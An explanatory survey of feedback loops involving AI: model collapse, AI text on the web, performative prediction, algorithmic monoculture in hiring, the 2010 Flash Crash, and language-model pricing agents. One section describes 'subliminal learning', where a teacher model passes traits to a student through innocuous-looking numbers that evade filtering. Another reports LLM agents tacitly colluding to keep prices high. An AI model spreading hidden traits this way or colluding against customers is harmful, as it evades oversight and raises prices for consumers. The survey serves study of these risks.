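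Σ (real fraction of the new batch) × (new batch as a fraction of all data so far)

If all batches are the same size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t in round t. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, any constant fraction of real data is enough, even 1%. The fraction can also fall towards zero, as long as it does so slowly enough.

However, convergence can take a very long time. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves at the same rate as it would with real data alone. Above half, it improves more slowly. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds with real data alone, but about 32 times as many with 90% synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator with different shares of real data.

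*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof of "strong model collapse" in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This and Turgeman and Tirer's result seem to conflict, but they can both be true because they address different questions. The proof concerns whether adding more flawed data keeps helping, while Turgeman and Tirer study whether errors die out over many rounds as the source of the synthetic data also improves. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that the outcome also depends on how good the first model was, and that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

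Average error can also be the wrong measure to watch. *SynthSentry* (2026) points to experiments in which language models stayed fluent while becoming less factually accurate. A reader, or an automatic filter that favors good prose, could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

### How much of the web is AI-made?

In the largest recent measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 33% among pages only in English and 17% among pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

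AI-detection software makes mistakes in both directions, so researchers can't simply count the pages it flags. The basic correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For example, if a detector catches 72.5% of AI text, wrongly flags 4.5% of human text and flags 21% of all pages, the true share is about 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with two detectors and error rates that vary by type of page. They measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of bilingual ones. In tests on output from 2023-era models, it caught only 36% of AI text in other languages. The English estimate is therefore more reliable than the others.

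Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) gives a much lower figure, although it used the same archive and the same main detector. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, Pew found signs of AI on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew could find a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15% of pages, and these pages may not be typical.

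Pew didn't correct its count for detector errors, but that explains only part of the gap. If its detector caught 72.5% of AI text and never flagged human text, the corrected share would be about 14%, still far below 33%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices, such as the minimum page length and how strong a signal must be for a page to count. AI text seems to be common on the English-language web and to have grown quickly, but its exact share is still uncertain.

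The trend is uncertain too. If the share on English-only pages kept rising at its recent rate of 10.8 percentage points a year, it would pass half in early 2028. But Visokay and colleagues also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026.

These figures don't measure the AI share of a training set. Developers filter what they collect, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large collections from before AI text became widespread. AI text is also most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked and about 6% on American government and university domains. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text, but may also miss the small sites where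 people write about rare subjects.

### Why developers use synthetic data on purpose

Developers also generate training data deliberately, and training on it often improves their models. Kolt and colleagues note that synthetic data was central to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step before answering. These improvements are consistent with the research on collapse because developers select the data before training on it.

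Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and a checking program accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 300 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted solutions are right. A model trained on the accepted solutions can become better than the model that produced them. The improvement comes from the checker, which supplies information the first model lacked, whereas no new information enters the simple Gaussian loop after the first generation.

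Checking works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics or computer code. Good essays and fair summaries of political disputes have no comparable test, and people who rate them can favor whatever they already like. Even a perfect checker guards only against errors, so if every accepted proof uses the same method, the next model may learn that method and forget the others.

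Developers also train small "student" models on the output of larger "teacher" models to save money, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes. The student may then learn things that nobody meant to teach it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

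A person or program filtering the data would find nothing in the numbers to remove. A harmless preference for cats makes the effect easy to measure, but a harmful tendency could pass in the same way.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so it is a risk mainly within one developer's family of models or among products built on the same published model. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Even with a shared base model, a student inherits the trait only some of the time.

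The 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could reduce the danger by changing the training method. But OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can test the explanation properly only on open models, and the cause remains unconfirmed for the strongest demonstrations of the effect.

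### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also alter its future training data without generating any of it. A house-price algorithm does this when its forecasts push up the prices it later learns from. Perdomo and colleagues called this "performative prediction" and gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to 1928 work on economic forecasting.

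Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its last version helped to create. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out when this process settles. Three quantities matter:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the model's error, which determines the direction in which training moves the parameters.
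- γ is the minimum curvature of the error. The steeper the sides of the valley around the best parameters, the less a given push moves the bottom.

A change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε. That shift moves the next model by at most εβ/γ, which is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. If εβ/γ < 1, the theorem guarantees that retraining converges on a single stable model. Otherwise the theorem does not apply, though a particular system may still converge.

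For a forecast judged by its squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose raising a house-price forecast by £10,000 raises the eventual price by £6,000. If a forecast starts £10,000 above its stable level, the next will be £6,000 above it, then £3,600, and the gap will keep shrinking. If buyers instead raised the price by £11,000, each forecast would be further from the stable level than the last, until buyers ran out of money or stopped believing the algorithm.

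A loop that settles can still do harm. With a gain of 0.6, a lasting £10,000 rise in what people would otherwise pay eventually raises the price by £25,000. The forecast is then accurate again, so testing its accuracy would not reveal that it helped make houses more expensive. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that a stable model need not be the best one available.

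The same condition applies to recommendation algorithms, which learn from choices they have influenced. Kolt and colleagues don't give a measured gain for recommendations or house prices.

The same calculation applies to model collapse. Suppose a developer in the Gaussian example discards the old data each round and draws a new batch, of which a fraction α comes from the current model. Each round then multiplies an error in the mean by α on average, so the loop gain equals the synthetic share. A 24% synthetic batch passes on about a quarter of the error, while an entirely synthetic batch passes on all of it. Language models are far more complicated than a bell curve, but this explains why a moderate amount of fresh human data can be so effective.

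### Which loops exist outside the laboratory?

| Loop | Observed in use | Shown by experiment or proof | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text on the web | A growing share of the pages in a major source of training data | Quality falls when synthetic data replace real data; accumulation usually limits the damage | Web pollution has made leading models worse |
| Deliberate synthetic data | Developers use them to build successful models | Untested output can reduce variety | Selected data are slowly narrowing what all models know |
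| Predictions and recommendations | People act on them, and their actions become data | Retraining settles if the loop gain is below 1 | AI forecasts bring a real housing market close to a gain of 1 |
| Hidden traits | No known case | Traits pass between some related models | Harmful traits spread through the industry this way |

Continuing progress in AI is good evidence that synthetic data do not quickly make models useless. It is much weaker evidence that models are losing nothing, because a model's average score can rise while it loses rare facts or small languages. A developer could test for such losses by training two otherwise identical large models, one with web pages from after 2022 and one without, and comparing how well they handle rare facts and small languages.

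## What happens when many services rely on the same few models and clouds?

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of the qualified people who apply to them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, and it gives an applicant the same result each time, the chance is one in ten.

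An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 10% error rate whether their errors were independent or came from a shared model. If 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, there are about 10,000 wrongful rejections in either case. With independent errors, these fall on about 6,500 people, most of whom are wrongly rejected by only one or two employers. With a shared model, they fall on 1,000 people, each rejected by all ten.

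Even a small overlap in errors can matter. Suppose the employers use ten different models that all wrongly reject the same unusual 1% of qualified applicants, such as people with a rare foreign degree. Their other errors are independent, and each employer still rejects 10% of qualified applicants overall. The correlation between any two employers' errors is only about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yet all ten employers reject about one qualified applicant in 100, a hundred million times the rate if all their errors were independent.

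Researchers call this shared reliance a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and three colleagues called its effect on people "outcome homogenisation". They argued that models can fail the same people even when the models share only some components, such as training data.

### One vendor and 156 employers

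Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real job applications. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose online games measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job. Between 2018 and 2022, the company assessed 3.4 million applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

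Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. If the decisions had been independent and every position had turned away the overall average of 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that 4% is only about 20 people.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every firm was almost exactly what it would be if the firms had decided independently.

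The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. The economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even independent judges would often reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for only a handful of jobs, so they could still be rejected everywhere they applied. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely but still realistically, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

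### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

The harm can extend to employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can all choose the same, more accurate algorithm and still end up with worse staff.

Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

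If both firms use their recruiters, the firm that goes first misses her 40% of the time. The second firm's recruiter judges independently and prefers her to the remaining ordinary candidate 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the runner-up on the same list, so one of them hires her whenever she is not ranked last, which is 85% of the time.

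The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Whatever its rival does, each firm does better with the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, given two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking was less accurate. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. If both firms use this algorithm,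 each does only as well as it would by keeping its recruiter while its rival used the algorithm. That is worse than if both used recruiters, because the rival's ranking would then be less accurate. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a reason to adopt it, but still leaves them worse off than if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, it would beat the two recruiters if it ranked the outstanding candidate first more than 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also proves a limit on the loss. Firms that each choose their own method get at least half the total value that the best possible choice of methods would give. In the example, the best choice is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiter, and together they find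 the candidate 91% of the time instead of 85%.

This guarantee is weak because it allows half the value to be lost, although they find it reassuring. It also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as rankings become more biased, and disappears if the bias is unlimited. Critics of monoculture fear this kind of bias, where a shared algorithm systematically underrates good candidates.

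### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A different supplier's model gives an applicant a second chance only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

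Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can lead models to agree more often than random guessing would predict. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that 46 models made highly consistent errors in everyday reasoning, and that people made some of the same ones. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced other shared error patterns to a preference for certain answer letters, though this result depended largely on one small model. The cause makes little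 difference to a person whom every model misjudges, but it affects the remedy, because switching suppliers won't help if the question misleads everyone.

Later studies found overlap in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites other research that gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models that judge the quality of other systems' answers. The average correlation was 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

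A standard formula shows what such correlations cost. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has correlation r, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent models:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 4.8.

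A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. When models failed on the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weaker models the same weight as the best one also made the vote less accurate. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the models on a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out which errors they share, then choosing a voting method based on the results.

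Correlated errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A developer who relies on such a judge may miss the most widespread errors.

Training can improve models while making their decisions overlap more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between pairs of invented job applicants before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but the share of applicants whom the models consistently excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations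 of race, sex and age, mainly because the models favoured younger applicants. Some of the increase reflects better judgement, since good judges should agree about a poor match, but that doesn't justify the age bias.

### What if the number of jobs is fixed?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics forget that the employers who reject a qualified applicant, as in the opening example, still have jobs to fill. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, although sharing an algorithm changes which ten. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result and so is aware of the problem.

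A simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of the argument. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have been excluded. But when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers, the people hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received many offers and took the best, leaving the other jobs for the next people on the list. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying to every firm, which helps people who can't do so.

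The argument is much weaker where places aren't fixed. A bank can lend to everyone it considers creditworthy, and a doctor can treat every patient who is correctly diagnosed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hires everyone above a set score, a shared algorithm excludes more people. They describe this as a case with fewer jobs, which is unlikely in a labour market but quite possible for loans or medical care.

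They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent one would account for new qualifications and recent work. Whether an algorithm does this depends on the vendor. The company in the 2026 hiring study kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application in that period.

### Shared clouds

Services that use different models can still fail together if those models run on the same cloud, meaning computers that a company rents out over the internet. Suppose a hospital can use either of two AI services, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the hospital loses both for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud they share, the hospital loses both for at least 44 hours a year.

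In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services including Snapchat, Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity. Amazon traced it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left the address record of a widely used database empty. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages Amazon's servers had to reconnect with a huge number of them, and many attempts timed out and went back into the queue. These retries kept the backlog from clearing until engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system.

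A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach. The two products compete and use different models, but a customer who had paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both. Cloudflare found that a change to a database had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that read it crashed. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours.

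Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had roughly 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A chip shortage takes effect more slowly than a cloud outage because chips already in use keep running, but building another factory can take years.

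Market shares are an imperfect guide to this risk. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from separate companies may reject the same people, and that one company's models may differ in whom they reject. Similarly, two small firms that rent from the same cloud region fail together, though two regions owned by one firm may fail separately.

### When is variety worth its cost?

Sharing models and clouds has advantages. Reusing a large model costs much less than training a new one. A large supplier can afford a better security team than ten small ones, and can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. A single supplier is also easier to audit. The study of 156 employers was possible only because one vendor held all the data. But Kolt and colleagues note that an attack that works on one model can also work on others with a similar design, so the reward for finding a flaw grows with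 the number of users.

Whether sharing a system is worthwhile depends partly on how the harm from failures adds up. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a system that fails on 1% of days. If each failure does the same damage regardless of the others, the average damage is the same whether or not the systems fail together. But if patients can go to a neighbouring hospital when only one system is down, simultaneous failures are much worse. If the damage equals the square of the number of failures that day, it averages about 0.11 per day with independent systems and 1 with a shared one. The shared system would have to fail about nine times less often to be equally safe. Trading programs that all sell on the same signal raise a similar problem.

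To improve decisions, variety also has to add new information. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, separate algorithms with independent errors selected better candidates than a single algorithm of the same quality. A single algorithm that averaged all their estimates did best. But someone has to build and maintain the separate algorithms, and averaging helps less when they share errors. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, the newest models gave employers the best results even though they agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. Replacing a strong model with a weak one just to add variety can therefore make decisions worse.

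Hedden and Raghavan think the best argument for variety may be that it helps people discover what a single system would overlook. They simulated users choosing between two options whose quality nobody knew at first. Each user picked whichever had done better so far, so if the better option had an unlucky start, users might abandon it and never learn that it was better. When users were split into groups that didn't share results, they collectively identified the better option more often, because some groups kept trying it. A shared hiring algorithm could deliberately experiment by recommending candidates whose prospects are uncertain, but each employer would bear the loss from its own bad hires, while its competitors would also benefit from what the algorithm learned.

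## How do trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another cause harm?

Algorithms in a market affect one another through prices and orders, even if their owners have never been in contact. One program sells, the price falls, and a second program sells because of the fall. Shops' pricing programs also respond to one another, but they may cause harm by keeping prices too high.

Finance has the longest record of such interactions, and much of it predates modern AI. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes two early cases. In October 1987, American institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares automatically as the market fell. In August 2007, investment funds all sold at once after using similar calculations to choose similar shares.

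### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By the early afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were down more than 4%, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. They then fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* sets out their findings.

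At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size.

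The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down share prices too.

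In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so the higher volume made it sell faster.

The loop gain of this rule depends on how often other traders resell each contract. To use invented numbers, if each contract the program sold led to five trades in the next minute, the program would respond by selling another 0.45 contracts. If it led to twelve, the program would sell another 1.08, and its sales would grow each minute until it had sold everything it was meant to sell. A 9% limit that sounds cautious can therefore fail to keep sales from growing.

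At 2:45:28 the E-mini reached its low of 1,056, and the exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. Prices then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and others withdrew their offers to buy. Some shares in large companies traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading normally again.

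A test of any one firm's program would probably have missed the danger. The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and a firm that stops trading when prices look wrong is being prudent. But when many firms stop together, sellers can't find buyers, and prices look even more wrong to the firms that remain.

The regulators' account gives one seller a large role in the crash, which is open to dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still unclear.

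The fund's program followed one fixed rule, so the crash is good evidence that fast, simple programs can do serious damage together, but much weaker evidence about what more capable systems would do. An AI agent might have noticed the falling price and sold more slowly, as a human trader probably would have. It might also have recognised the start of a rush to sell and tried to get out before everyone else.

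### How pricing programs can avoid competing

Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market can arrive at this behaviour by themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the same market.

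In that market, two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 each to make. If we work out the profits from its demand formula, we get:

| What the firms charge | First firm's profit per period | Second firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge the price a monopolist would choose, $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| The first cuts its price to $1.66, the second stays at $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

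A firm that considers only the current period will cut its price, because it then earns $41 instead of $34. But if its rival responds by charging the competitive price in the next period, the firm earns only $22 in that period. Its earnings over the two periods are $63, compared with $68 if it had left its price alone. A single period of punishment is therefore enough to make cutting the price less profitable than keeping it. At the higher price, customers pay about 31% more than they would under competition.

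Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but with enough practice they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it for several periods, with the punishment gradually fading.

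Critics doubted that pricing programs would learn to collude in real markets. The programs needed at least hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would take centuries for a firm that changes its prices once a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the real market might differ from the simulation. Competitors could also learn how such a program behaves and exploit it. And the simulated market had two equal firms, steady demand and no newcomers, all of which make collusion easier.

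### Evidence from German petrol stations

Real markets provide some evidence too. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices more often and respond to rivals faster. Stations that expected their margins to rise might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make the software's effect on margins look larger than it was. To reduce this bias, the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters depends less on local conditions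 at any one station.

A 2020 working paper reports that margins rose by about 9% on average at fuel stations that adopted pricing algorithms, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the algorithms and hardly changed if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted them.

This pattern is hard to explain by efficiency alone, because better software should also have helped stations without competitors. The delay also fits programs that gradually learned to avoid competing. But nobody outside the companies could inspect the programs, and learning isn't the only possible explanation. A fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes also removes most of the reward for cutting, without any learning.

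### Language models that set prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives two reasons why language models are more plausible candidates for real use than Q-learning. The objection about training time does not apply to them, because their developers have already trained them on a huge range of text. A firm can also give one its sales figures and tell it in plain English to make money.

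Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods. Each received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written. Neither was told that its competitor was a computer program. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profit. The other noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A manager could easily write either version without suspecting that the difference mattered.

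To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the models' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. With so few mentions, the notes alone prove little. The researchers then returned to an early period of each run, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model continue. The model set substantially higher prices than it had before, which is better evidence that such plans affect what the models do.

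The models also tended to match each other's price increases and cuts for several periods, as the Q-learning programs had. But under the first version of the instructions, some prices rose so far above the monopoly level that both firms would have earned more by charging less. A well-run cartel wouldn't set prices that high, so some of the high prices may result from poor judgement.

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the firms use different pricing agents, face random changes in demand or sell products that are not equally appealing. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4. The market was still a simulation in which every firm could see every price, whereas real firms often face hidden discounts, new competitors and customers who bargain.

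Pricing agents can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. Language models did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to supply. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates financial markets in which traders with private information use learning programs. The same team had earlier found that such programs could keep traders' profits above the competitive level.

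Human managers sometimes do the same. In a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, cited by Fish and colleagues, managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others undercut their rivals and earned less. If better reasoning about profit leads to higher prices, then improving the models won't solve this problem. The problem may also spread, since Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have all begun to use generative AI in pricing, though this doesn't show that their prices are collusive.

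### Would AI investors start a run?

A mutual fund can suffer a run much as a bank can. When investors ask for their money back, the fund has to sell assets, and if it sells quickly it gets a poor price. The investors who stay bear that loss, so each has a reason to leave if the others are leaving.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB), tested how AI investors behave in this situation. (The ECB publishes such papers without endorsing their conclusions.) They imagined a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could choose between taking $1 now and waiting. The other 20 always waited. If W investors left early, each of those who stayed received:

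(50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ

θ (theta) measures how well the fund's investments are doing, and the 1.25 means that the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay out $1. When θ is 0.6, an investor who waits gets $1.20 if nobody leaves, exactly $1 if 20 others leave, and only about 79 cents if 29 do. Each investor therefore does best by staying or leaving as most of the others do.

Whatever the others do, an investor does better to leave when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above about 0.77. Between these values, either a full run or no run can be stable. The researchers compared Q-learning programs, which practised for 500,000 rounds, with DeepSeek's R1, a language model that read a description of the game and chose once. They called R1 separately for each of the 30 investors.

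Both kinds of investor chose correctly when the answer didn't depend on the others. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The thirty language-model investors split, although they were copies of one model with its randomness set to zero and had all received the same description. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some prepared for the worst.

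The researchers then added a risk of default. The investments now paid a share of 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, instead of a share of 2θ with certainty. The average payment was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choice as before. The language-model investors did, but the Q-learning investors began to leave far too often, even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did.

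This happens because of how the programs learn. After each round, a program moves its estimate of what an action is worth one-tenth of the way towards the latest result. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and the program correctly estimates that staying is worth $1.60. A default pays nothing, so it lowers the estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row bring the estimate down to about 94 cents, less than the certain $1 from leaving. The chance that any given five consecutive rounds all end in default is one in 3,125, but such a streak is likely to occur at some point in 500,000 rounds. The program then starts to leave, so it no longer gets the results that would correct its estimate. Its departure also lowers the payment to everyone who stays, which lowers their estimates too.

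This effect took longer to appear when the programs learned more slowly, and it was weaker when a default caused smaller losses. Programs that never stopped experimenting would have kept testing whether staying had become worthwhile, but Anand and colleagues consider endless experimentation unrealistic because experiments cost money.

In another version, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. The language-model investors now agreed much more on how to decide. They all reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and they behaved almost exactly as economic theory predicts. The Q-learning investors left more often than the theory predicts when the estimates were less accurate.

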